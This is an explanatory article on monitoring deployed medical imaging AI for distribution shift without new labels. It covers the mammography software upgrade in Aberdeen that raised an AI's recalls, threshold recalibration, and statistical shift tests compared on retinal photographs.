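# Detecting distribution shift in a deployed medical imaging model without new labels, and using it to trigger retraining

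## Why a deployed imaging model can fail when its scans change

A medical imaging model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a scan, such as a mammogram or retinal photograph, and returns a score for how strongly the scan resembles those of people with a disease. Developers train the model on a large set of scans with known diagnoses, then validate it on scans they held back. The validation results apply to scans and patients like the ones used in development. Distribution shift is a difference between those scans or patients and the ones the model is used on after deployment. These differences are common because hospitals replace scanners, manufacturers update software, and clinics start serving different patients.

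The correct answer for a scan, called its label, comes from an expert's reading, a biopsy or later follow-up. Labels often arrive years late or not at all, so hospitals and manufacturers can't rely on them to check a deployed model's answers. Instead, they compare each recent batch of scans, called a window, with a reference set of scans representative of the validation data.

### From a scan to a decision

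Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial product on mammograms from the breast screening programme of the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The product returns a score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means stronger suspicion of cancer. Blum and colleagues chose a decision threshold, the score at which the product starts to flag scans, of 23. This value gave the best sum of sensitivity and specificity (both defined below) over all 22,673 mammograms. Radiologists had found 115 cancers at screening, and another 15 were found within a year.

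| | Cancer | No cancer found | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 23 or higher (flagged) | 109 | about 4,100 | about 4,210 |
| Score below 23 | 21 | about 18,440 | about 18,460 |
| All | 130 | 22,543 | 22,673 |

(The rounded counts follow from the percentages that Blum and colleagues published.)

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flags, here 109 of 130, or 84%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free scans that it does not flag, here 82%. The recall rate is the share of everyone screened who is called back for further tests. It would be 18.6% if every flag led to a recall, but in practice radiologists decide which flagged patients to recall.

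All three numbers depend on the threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy scans flagged as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUC measures only ranking, it can stay high while the decisions go wrong. If a new scanner added ten points to every score, AUC would not change, but a fixed threshold would flag far more people.

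Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 National Health Service (NHS) sites in London, with a threshold chosen on older scans. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the historical data, but at one of the two screening services the system's recall rate was 11.3%, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader.

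A model that flags too few scans is harder to notice than one that flags too many, because a low recall rate draws few complaints until the missed cancers are found. In the Swiss data, the threshold of 23 flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines, where it caught 23 of 35 cancers.

### What can shift

P(image) is how often each kind of image turns up among the model's cases, and P(diagnosis given image) is how often people with that kind of image have the disease. Their product is the full distribution of images and diagnoses, so any distribution shift must change at least one of them.

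Covariate shift changes P(image) but not P(diagnosis given image). The review *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common causes in imaging. A model can fail under this shift because it has learned only an approximation of P(diagnosis given image), fitted to the images its developers had. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that nothing guarantees the model's performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data. Its hypothetical example is a brain tumour model developed on a high-resolution research scanner with mostly older patients, then used on weaker hospital scanners with patients of other ages. Image quality changes, and so do the size and appearance of the brains.

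The scanner part of that example is acquisition shift, a change in how images are made. There is a lot of room for it in mammography. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British machines over about a year. It found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software, and Siemens machines with radiation doses from 80% to 150% of the standard. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI systems, but some clearly matter. A software upgrade in Scotland sharply raised one system's recalls, and in Kelly and colleagues' historical data the recall rate was 6.3% on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on a newer one.

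Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count acquisition shift as a form of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but P(diagnosis given image) stays the same. A new scanner can change both. If it blurs small lesions away, a clean-looking image becomes weaker evidence of health than it was before.

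Prevalence shift is a change in how common a disease is among the people scanned, while its appearance on scans stays the same. Suppose a model flags chest X-rays with a certain shadow, which appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the rest. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, 1,000 X-rays produce 80 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 47% of flagged patients are ill. When pneumonia season ends and only 2% have it, 1,000 X-rays produce 16 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so only 14% of flagged patients are ill, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

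In screening, where disease is rare, a change in prevalence barely affects the recall rate. If cancer became twice as common in the Swiss programme, the 18.6% recall rate in the table would rise to only about 19.0%, because nearly all the women flagged are healthy. A large jump in recalls there therefore suggests that the images have changed.

Concept shift is a change in P(diagnosis given image), so the same image can now correspond to a different diagnosis. Castro and colleagues give the examples of health centres using slightly different grading scales, and of senior radiologists labelling scans at one centre while trainees label them at another. They see no clear remedy except relabelling, unless one knows how the change came about.

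Several shifts usually happen at once. Kelly and colleagues found a shift in London eight years after the scans they had used to tune their system. They attributed it to new machines, higher specificity among human readers, and differences in case mix.

### Why the labels come late

A suspicious mammogram leads to a biopsy within weeks, but an unsuspicious one leads to no immediate follow-up. Mackenzie and colleagues note that an image ideally counts as normal only after a later screening has confirmed it. British women are screened every three years, so Kelly and colleagues followed their historical cases for 39 months, but in their live test they could wait only three months.

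Waiting longer for labels can change them. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) measured the sensitivity of Swedish radiologists against labels built from different lengths of follow-up. Sensitivity was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. The radiologists' readings were the same throughout, but each added year brought in cancers they had not flagged, some of them perhaps invisible at the time. A hospital that judges its model on quick labels is therefore leaving out cancers that longer follow-up would reveal.

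Biopsied cases also do not represent everyone. In skin cancer, the example Castro and colleagues give, doctors biopsy only lesions that already look suspicious. Expert readings avoid that problem but are expensive. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, call the cost of expert annotation prohibitive for building a new model from scratch.

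### How a test raises an alarm

Without labels, the comparison with the reference set has to use the images or numbers computed from them. A two-sample test can compare the model's scores on the two sets of scans (an output-based test) or numerical summaries of the images produced by a neural network (a feature-based test).

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that the window and the reference set come from the same distribution and any difference between them is due to chance. It summarizes the difference as one number and calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a number at least that large. Before looking at the result, the hospital sets a significance level, commonly 5%, and treats any p-value below it as an alarm. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, which concerns a model that checks the position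 of feeding tubes on chest X-rays, a two-sample test gave a p-value of .41 when nothing had shifted and below .001 when the images came from another manufacturer's equipment.

The significance level of a shift test is the rate at which it raises false alarms by chance when nothing has shifted. Roschewitz and colleagues repeatedly drew unshifted sets of scans and found that, in most cases, about 5% of the sets triggered an alarm, as expected at a 5% significance level. A hospital testing once a week at this level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

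Power is the probability that a test raises the alarm when a shift is real, and it grows with the number of scans. For example, take the two Hologic machines in Kelly and colleagues' study, and suppose a clinic switches from the older one, with a normal recall rate of 6.3%, to the newer one, with a rate of 10.9%. In a window of 100 scans, one expects about 6 flags before the switch and 11 after it. But the old machine produces 11 or more flags by chance about 5% of the time, so a test that allows 5% false alarms must set its threshold at 11. The new machine reaches that threshold only about half the time, so the test misses the shift in the other half. In a window of 1,000 scans, the expected counts are 63 and 109, the old machine rarely exceeds 75 by chance, and the test almost never misses the shift.

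The threshold remains wrong during the wait for 1,000 scans. With enough scans, a test will also detect differences too small to matter to any patient, because a p-value measures how surprising a difference is, not how harmful it is. A real shift can therefore trigger an alarm even when the model performs as well as before.

### What no label-free test can detect

Consider two years at one clinic.

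- Year 1: 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a certain spot. Everyone with the spot has the disease, and nobody else does.
- Year 2: the same 1,000 images, pixel for pixel, but doctors have learned that the spot is harmless.

The model flags the same 100 people in both years, but all of the flags are correct in year 1 and all are wrong in year 2. Neither P(image) nor any score has changed, so a method that uses only images or scores gets identical input in both years and must return the same result. This is pure concept shift, and the paper *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the same limit. Without labels, one can detect a change in the images, whether or not the diagnoses also change, but never a change in the diagnoses alone.

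Collecting more unlabelled scans gives a more precise estimate of P(image) but leaves the labels as uncertain as before. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a proof in which labels move between two regions of images while every unlabelled observation stays the same.

The limit also applies when the images change. If a new window for the pneumonia model has 310 shadows per 1,000 X-rays, up from 170, at least two explanations fit the images equally well. One is an epidemic. If the disease looks the same as before, 30% of patients would now have pneumonia and 240 of the 310 flags would be correct. Another is that the clinic has taken on patients with more shadows of every cause, in the old proportions. Under this covariate shift, 47% of flagged patients would have pneumonia, as before, and only 146 flags would be correct.

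*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that, without further assumptions, one can work out a model's accuracy on new unlabelled data only if the available data and any assumptions about the shift allow a single possible P(diagnosis given image). Assuming pure prevalence shift meets this condition, as does assuming pure covariate shift if the new images stay within the range of the old. A method that is right under one of these assumptions will be wrong under the other. Label-free monitoring can therefore work, but its accuracy estimate always depends partly on what the hospital believes caused the shift.

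### What to do about an alarm

The response that takes the least work is to look for the cause before changing the model. Image files carry a header with the software version and processing settings, so a technician can often see that something changed on a given date. Mackenzie and colleagues found the headers hard to use because each manufacturer stores its processing settings in a different place, often as an unexplained string of letters and numbers.

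Recalibration adjusts the scores or the decision threshold without changing the model. Kelly and colleagues recalibrated after about two weeks, using the recall rate in place of the missing labels and aiming to keep the system's rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. At one service the recall rate fell to 6.7%, against 4.7% for the human. At the other it was still 10%, more than five points too high. Changing the threshold only trades missed cancers against needless recalls; it does not improve how the model ranks scans. When Blum and colleagues lowered the threshold for the Philips machine from 23 to 16, it caught 27 of the 35 cancers instead of 23, but they had labels to check against and still judged its performance poor. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction designed for prevalence shift can do serious damage when the real cause is a change in the images.

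Getting new labels is the only response that measures accuracy directly. This is slow in screening, because 1,000 Swiss mammograms picked at random would contain about six cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers to measure performance in a subgroup of patients to within five percentage points.

Retraining, which updates the model's internal parameters using new labelled scans, is the most demanding fix. Ong and colleagues' model for outlining a layer of blood vessels behind the retina was developed on healthy eyes and made large errors on eyes with macular degeneration. Retraining it on newly annotated scans of diseased eyes fixed the example they show. But the team then had to consider catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill (here, outlining the layer in healthy eyes) while learning a new one, so a retrained model needs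 to be validated again. Mackenzie and colleagues doubt that a single centre will have enough labelled cases to retrain a model, though it may have enough to reset a threshold.

Researchers disagree about how to choose among these. Roschewitz and colleagues base the choice on the type of shift. Ong and colleagues think the source of the shift matters less than how far performance has fallen, and Kelly and colleagues similarly expect a new threshold to be enough for moderate shifts and retraining to be needed for large ones. Severity seems the better guide when it can be measured, but measuring it requires labels, while one can make an educated guess at the type of shift without them. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), who worked with hospital records instead of images, use the shift alarm to trigger retraining because labels arrive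 too late to wait for. A hospital that adopts this rule will sometimes retrain a model that was still working well.

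## A mammography software upgrade in Scotland that tripled the AI's recalls

NHS Grampian runs breast screening for the area around Aberdeen, in north-east Scotland. In *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a commercial AI product would work there by running it retrospectively on mammograms the service had taken between April 2016 and March 2019. Human readers had already decided which women to call back, so the AI's recall rates below are those it would have had if its flags had counted.

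The product was Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. It gives each screening examination one score from 0 to 1, based on the four standard images, and Kheiron's preset threshold for recall was 0.1117. The data came from 55,916 screens, in which the service had found 450 cancers. All five mammography machines were the same model, Hologic's Selenia Dimensions, and de Vries and colleagues knew of no differences between them when they began.

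### The preset threshold

Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled 26,671 of them (47.7%), while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia flagged 438 of the 450 cancers, and would have recalled about 60 other women for each one.

Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. Google's system had trouble with the same two models, the older and newer Hologic machines in Kelly and colleagues' historical data.

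The Scottish team then gave Kheiron 16,204 screens with their outcomes, which Kheiron used to calculate a threshold of 0.2938 for this site. Because the five machines were identical, one threshold should have been enough.

### A jump on a different date for each machine

At the new threshold, Mia's recall rate was fairly steady until it suddenly jumped on four of the five machines. The date of the jump differed from machine to machine, and nobody had changed Mia during the period. De Vries and colleagues found from the image headers that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept version 1.7 throughout.

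| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 45,660 | 10,256 |
| Cancers found at screening | 384 | 66 |
| Mia's monthly recall rate at 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Threshold that the study finally adopted | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

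(The ranges run from the lowest month to the highest. The numbers of screens and cancers follow from the published counts for the first reader.)

The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade caused the rise in recalls, because a change in the women attending would be unlikely to follow the upgrade schedule machine by machine. If the team had plotted a single recall rate for the whole service, the four steps would probably have looked like a gradual rise, which is much easier to attribute to a change in patients.

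De Vries and colleagues could not identify which part of version 1.8 caused the rise in the AI's recalls, but they noted that the update included several enhancements that may affect the images. The human readers' recall rate stayed roughly the same after the update, and their accuracy was, if anything, slightly better.

### Detecting the jump without labels

A clinic using Mia live could have caught this within weeks, without waiting for diagnoses, by plotting its recall rate on a control chart, which shows limits for the rate's normal variation. Even in the month with the lowest rate after the upgrade, Mia flagged 79 of 332 women. At the highest monthly rate before the upgrade, it would have flagged about 44, and a difference that large would almost never arise by chance.

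Specificity must have dropped, because the jump added at least ten flags per hundred women, and only about one in a hundred had a cancer found at her screening or before the next one.

An upgrade that made tumours fainter and harmless tissue more suspicious could raise the recall rate while also causing the model to miss more cancers. The AUC of 0.95 does not rule this out, because it pools images from both software versions and four-fifths came from the old one. Setting a new threshold for each software version corrected most of the problem, which is better evidence that Mia still ranked women well. New thresholds would not have worked if the upgrade had badly disrupted the ranking.

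### Setting the new thresholds

The single site threshold of 0.2938 was a compromise between images from the old and new software. It was close to the 0.2712 that suited the old software but far below the 0.4319 that the new software needed. Kheiron therefore had to set a threshold for each version, but it had too few cancer cases from version 1.8.

The shortage matters because a threshold that must catch most cancers depends on the few lowest-scoring ones. If a clinic wants to catch 90% of cancers and has 20 to set the threshold with, it can miss two. The threshold then has to sit at the third-lowest score, and one unusual tumour can move it a long way. To make the estimate more stable, de Vries and colleagues added 35 cancers, all from one machine after its upgrade. At the usual rate of 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, finding that many takes about 4,300 screens, or nearly three months of screening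 across the entire service.

Cancers used to set a threshold can't also be used to check it. That machine had 31 cancers left for testing, and Mia's sensitivity on them was 83.9% (95% confidence interval 66% to 95%).

For the final check, the team used 45,444 screens not used for calibration, which included 303 cancers. The preset threshold would have recalled 48.3% of these women and caught 298 of the cancers. The two new thresholds recalled 13.0% and caught 277, so recalibration avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and caught 261.

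Mia's recall rate of 13.0% is still above the UK's 9% limit for screening services with two readers. The comparison of cancers caught is also biased towards the human readers, because it counted only cancers that the service's ordinary reading had found. Mia would have flagged 47 of the 138 cancers that came to light between screenings.

A clinic could have raised the threshold without labels until the recall rate came back down, much as Kelly and colleagues did in London. But it would not have known how many cancers scored just below the new threshold.

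If every software version needs its own threshold, a single AI product would need at least 14 to cover the machines in Mackenzie and colleagues' national audit. De Vries and colleagues expected many centres to lack the data or expertise to set their own thresholds, and suggested a national framework with representative data instead.

### The same service in 2023

In its next study, the Aberdeen service used Mia on current patients and, because of what had happened with version 1.8, postponed all changes to its mammography machines until the study ended. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, followed 10,889 women between February and October 2023. Senior readers looked again at the mammograms of the 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged but the ordinary readers had cleared. They recalled 55 of these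 women and found 11 additional cancers.

By then the machines were running version 1.10. Kheiron recommended recalibrating before the start, but the team lacked the time and governance approvals, so the team used thresholds derived from the older scans. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation and the newer machine software may explain the difference. Mia had also moved to a new version, which makes the two rates hard to compare.

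Recalibrating was still not practical this time, even though the vendor had given a warning and the cause was familiar. Keeping the equipment unchanged was possible for a seven-month study, but a hospital can't refuse upgrades for years.

### Other equipment changes

At the Mayo Clinic in the United States, a change of scanner caused an obvious failure in a model that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain on CT scans. Specialists use the outlines to make 3D pictures. During 2024, the model crashed more and more often and returned no outline (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). The specialists then had to start from scratch, and their median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44.

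The cause was hard to find because staff reported the crashes one at a time, and each looked like a separate problem. Cook and colleagues noticed only after pooling the cases for an annual review that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which use a different kind of detector. The model handled some scans from those machines without trouble, but crashed on the very large images and thin slices that they often produced. Unlike in Aberdeen, changing a threshold could not have helped. The clinic stopped sending the model images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and built a new model for the new scanners.

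Missed findings are harder to notice than crashes. In *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose*, Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial product, already in use at their hospital, for detecting aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. They made 126 scans of an artificial head containing three aneurysms, varying the radiation dose and the reconstruction method (the calculation that turns X-ray measurements into an image).

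With the hospital's standard reconstruction and a dose of at least 8 mGy, the product marked the two larger aneurysms every time. With filtered back projection, a different reconstruction method, it marked one of them inconsistently at 15 and 19 mGy, although a higher dose normally gives a better picture. Five neuroradiologists saw all three aneurysms in every scan above 2 mGy. The experiment shows that an adjustment radiologists would consider harmless can make a product miss something they can still see. It doesn't show how often this happens in patients, because it used one artificial head with aneurysms smaller than the 5 mm minimum for which the US regulator had cleared the product.

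For that reason, complaints from radiologists are a poor alarm for an AI model, since people and models are sensitive to different things. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), an analysis of 28,278 mammograms, found that higher X-ray exposure went with lower specificity for a combination of AI models but not for radiologists. Stronger compression of the breast went with lower specificity for radiologists but not for the AI. Complaints do work for changes that bother people. After eight complaints, Hologic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) warned that a later software version for the same family of machines as Aberdeen's could blur one type of image.

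A clinic also can't predict from a machine's make whether scores will rise or fall. In Blum and colleagues' Swiss data, mammograms from Philips machines had a median score of 3, compared with 8 for those from GE machines, which is why the shared threshold flagged so few Philips mammograms. Schurz and colleagues found the opposite in Sweden with three other AI systems. When they set the threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% to 442%.

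A software change can also improve a model. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied an update to an ultrasound technique that measures the stiffness of a breast lump by how fast a vibration crosses the tissue. They had readings from the old and new software for the same 385 patients, and the average rose from about 3.0 to 4.8 metres per second. They ran three research models, all developed on the old software, on both sets of readings. The AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for the third. A test comparing the old and new readings would have raised the same alarm for all three models, even though two of them performed better on the new readings.

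## Retinal screening images: how three statistical tests detect a shift

In Aberdeen, the image headers showed when each machine's software had changed, and the AI's recall rate jumped at the same time. Some shifts happen without either sign. If a screening programme starts serving a different neighbourhood, the cameras and software stay the same, and each new image may look much like images in the reference set. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied whether statistical tests can detect such a change from the images alone, using 130,486 retinal photographs from several hospitals in California.

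The photographs came from patients with diabetes, which can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to grade each photograph from 0 (healthy) to 4 (the most advanced disease). Grade 2 or higher counts as referable, meaning the patient should see a specialist. On 26,150 test images, the model had a sensitivity of 66% for referable disease and a specificity of 98%. They acknowledge that this sensitivity is too low for clinical use, but they built the model only to study shifts.

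### How much the mix of patients matters

The model's results differed between groups of patients:

| Group | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | 261 | 50% | 96% |
| White | 2,977 | 54% | 99% |
| Asian | 1,273 | 60% | 98% |
| African descent | 1,979 | 63% | 98% |
| Latin American | 18,251 | 66% | 98% |
| Indian | 1,212 | 79% | 96% |
| Women | 15,641 | 66% | 98% |
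| Men | 10,501 | 66% | 98% |
| Patients with a co-morbidity, such as cataract or glaucoma | 2,555 | 82% | 96% |
| Patients without one | 23,595 | 58% | 98% |

The overall sensitivity of 66% mostly reflects Latin American patients, who supplied 70% of the test images. At a clinic with only White patients, the model would miss 46 of every 100 referable images instead of 34. The figure for Native American patients is uncertain because the published accuracy implies only about 45 referable images in that group, compared with at least 200 for White patients.

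### Why checking scans one at a time is not enough

A common safeguard is an outlier detector, which checks each image separately and flags any that are unlike those in the reference set. It can catch a badly blurred photograph or the wrong body part, but it misses a change in the mix of images, because each image in the new mix is ordinary on its own.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. It used an outlier detector called ODIN, which flags an image when the digit-reading model has unusually low confidence in its answer, and set it to let 95% of ordinary digits through. The model was then tested on only 5s. When it had been trained on every digit except 5, ODIN flagged 80% of the images. When it had been trained on all ten digits, ODIN flagged 4%, about the same share as for ordinary digits. The proportion of 5s had risen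 from roughly 10% to 100%, but they were not outliers because the model had been trained on many 5s.

The same thing can happen in a clinic. In the Californian data, 40% of the photographs were of only adequate quality, so one such photograph would not suggest a shift, but 500 in a row would.

Another option is to record each patient's characteristics and track the percentage of patients with each one. This misses shifts in characteristics that nobody records, and 23% of the Californian images came without the patient's ethnicity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found that unrecorded subgroups were common even in a set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays with over 80 recorded factors.

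### Testing the model's scores

The alternative is a two-sample test on the whole window. Koch and colleagues adapted their approach from *Failing Loudly* (2018) by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton.

The simplest version uses the numbers that the deployed model already produces. Researchers call it black box shift detection, because it needs only the model's outputs. For each photograph, the retinal model returns five probabilities, one for each grade. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes one grade at a time and finds the largest gap between two curves:

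D = the largest value, over all scores s, of |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|

F_ref(s) is the share of reference images with a score of s or less, and F_new(s) is the same share for the window. Suppose the model gives these probabilities of grade 2 to five reference images and five new ones:

- Reference: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60
- New: 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80

| Score s | Reference images at or below s | New images at or below s | Gap |
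|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.8, so D = 0.8. With so few scores, one can work out the p-value by hand. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, and if nothing has shifted, all of them are equally likely. In 20 of them the gap is at least 0.8, so the p-value is 20/252, or 0.079. This is above 0.05, so there is no alarm. If every new score had been higher than every reference score, D would have been 1. Only 2 of the 252 divisions give D = 1, so the p-value would have been 0.008.

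The retinal model needs five of these tests, one per grade. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a test detects a shift only if its p-value is at most 0.05/5 = 0.01. With five images in each group, only complete separation between the groups meets this threshold, while with 500 in each, a gap of about 0.10 is enough.

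The correction is cautious because the five probabilities add up to 1, so their p-values are related. In an experiment with partly covered digits, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*) found that the corrected test's false alarm rate was clearly below the 5% they had allowed. This caution also lowers the test's power.

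A clinic can use this test immediately, because it doesn't require training anything on the new images. But it can detect only the shifts that change the model's scores.

### Comparing images with a kernel

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the images themselves, using numerical summaries from a neural network. It requires a kernel, a function that measures how similar two summaries are. Rabanser and colleagues used this one:

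k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Here a and b are the summaries of two images, and ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them. Identical summaries have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The number σ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance, and Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between the images in the combined sample. The test statistic is then:

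MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

In this formula, x and x′ are two different reference images, and y and y′ are two different new images. If both groups come from the same distribution, a reference image resembles a new image about as much as it resembles another reference image, so the averages are nearly equal and MMD² is close to 0. If the new images differ, the similarity between the groups falls and MMD² rises.

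A permutation test gives the p-value. The computer pools all the images, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions in which MMD² is at least as large as in the real one. The reasoning is the same as with the 252 divisions above, but large samples have too many possible divisions to list, so the computer tries a random selection.

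Koch and colleagues used a more elaborate version, a deep kernel. They trained a network to reduce each photograph to 128 numbers that made the MMD between reference and new images as large as possible, then ran the test on images held back from training. Comparing every pair of images takes so much memory that they shrank the photographs from 512 × 512 pixels to 96 × 96.

### Training a network to spot the new images

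The classifier two-sample test is based on the idea that if nothing has shifted, nobody can tell which images are new. It works as follows:

1. Split the reference images and the new images into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a neural network on the training part to tell reference images from new ones. This requires no diagnoses, only the knowledge of which set each image came from.
3. Run the network on the test part, and raise an alarm if it does better than guessing.

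The held-back images are necessary because a network can memorize its training images and would then seem to distinguish even identical groups.

Rabanser and colleagues counted the network's correct answers and compared the total with what coin flips would produce. At a 5% significance level, the network would need at least 61 correct answers out of 100, or 532 out of 1,000. Koch and colleagues instead subtracted the network's average output for new images from its average output for reference images, and used a permutation test to get the p-value. This test uses the network's confidence as well as whether it is right.

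The network also ranks the new images by how much they differ from the reference set. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having experts label only the top-ranked images and checking how well the deployed model does on those. In their experiments, judging whether a shift was harmful took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling the full sample would. This could be a cheap way to follow up an alarm, although they already had the correct labels and a hospital would have to pay for them.

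### The first comparison of the tests

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, which they altered by adding noise, rotating them or removing some of the images of one kind. Overall, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's scores detected the most shifts. With 100 new images it detected 47% of them, compared with 43% for the best version of MMD and 21% for the classifier test. With 1,000 images the rates were 70%, 61% and 51%.

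Testing a model's scores should detect a shift well when only the mix of diagnoses changes. If the model responds differently to each diagnosis, a new mix must produce a new distribution of scores. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the method also worked for many other shifts.

The tests also detected a shift between the training and test images in the standard digit dataset, which people had assumed was split at random. The 6s in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this did not harm the model.

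### Which retinal shifts the tests found

Koch and colleagues simulated each shift by restricting the new images to a single group: women, patients with a co-morbidity, one ethnic group, or photographs of adequate quality. The reference images kept the full mix. They drew samples repeatedly and recorded how often each test detected a shift at a 5% significance level. The table below gives these detection rates for the classifier test and MMD, both trained on 1,000 reference images and 1,000 new images.

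| New images | Test | 50 test images | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-morbidity only | Classifier | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | MMD | 26% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
| Adequate quality only | Classifier | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| | MMD | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Women only | Classifier | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| | MMD | 9% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

The classifier test was the best overall. It found every quality and co-morbidity shift with about 1,000 new images, 500 for training and 500 for testing. It still did better than MMD on most shifts when Koch and colleagues gave it images as small as MMD's, so image size does not explain MMD's weaker results.

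The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test matched the classifier on the co-morbidity shift, where it needed only 100 images, probably because other eye diseases change the model's grades and therefore its scores. It did worse than the classifier on most other shifts. All three tests easily detected photographs of poorer quality than any in the reference set, and the classifier needed only about 150 new images to do so.

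Sex was by far the hardest shift to detect. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. After training on 1,000 images, the classifier test raised an alarm in 4% to 8% of runs, about as often as it would with no shift. It needed 30,000 training images to detect the shift in 79% of runs, and the other two tests never detected it reliably. In the 2023 study, Koch and colleagues trained the classifier on the full training data, and it detected the shift in 78% of runs with 100 test images and in all runs with 500. With the smaller images, it detected the shift in only 66% of runs with 500 test images, so the network was probably relying on fine detail.

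Missing this shift would have done little harm, since the model's sensitivity and specificity were the same for women and men. The co-morbidity shift was much easier to detect, and it would have raised sensitivity from 66% to 82% and lowered specificity from 98% to 96%.

The results for ethnicity are more encouraging. After training on 100 images, the classifier test and MMD both detected a window of only White patients every time. They needed 500 images to do the same for patients of African or Asian descent. A window of only Latin American patients was harder to detect, because they already made up most of the reference set. The classifier test needed about 2,000 training images to detect that shift nearly every time, and the other two tests missed it. Shifts towards small groups, for which validation results are least certain, are therefore easier to detect. But Koch and colleagues did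 not simulate a shift to Native American or Indian patients, the groups with the lowest and highest sensitivity.

False alarm rates stayed close to the chosen 5% for all three tests.

Real shifts are usually less extreme than a window containing a single group. When Koch and colleagues made low-quality photographs only somewhat more common than before, all three tests detected the shift less often, though the classifier test's detection rate fell least. They simulated only a few of the ways images can change, and recommend trying the tests on real shifts from a manufacturer's records before relying on them. The 2023 study came closer to a real change of site by using slides of lymph nodes from five hospitals. The classifier test reliably detected when all the new images came from one hospital, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's results varied from hospital to hospital.

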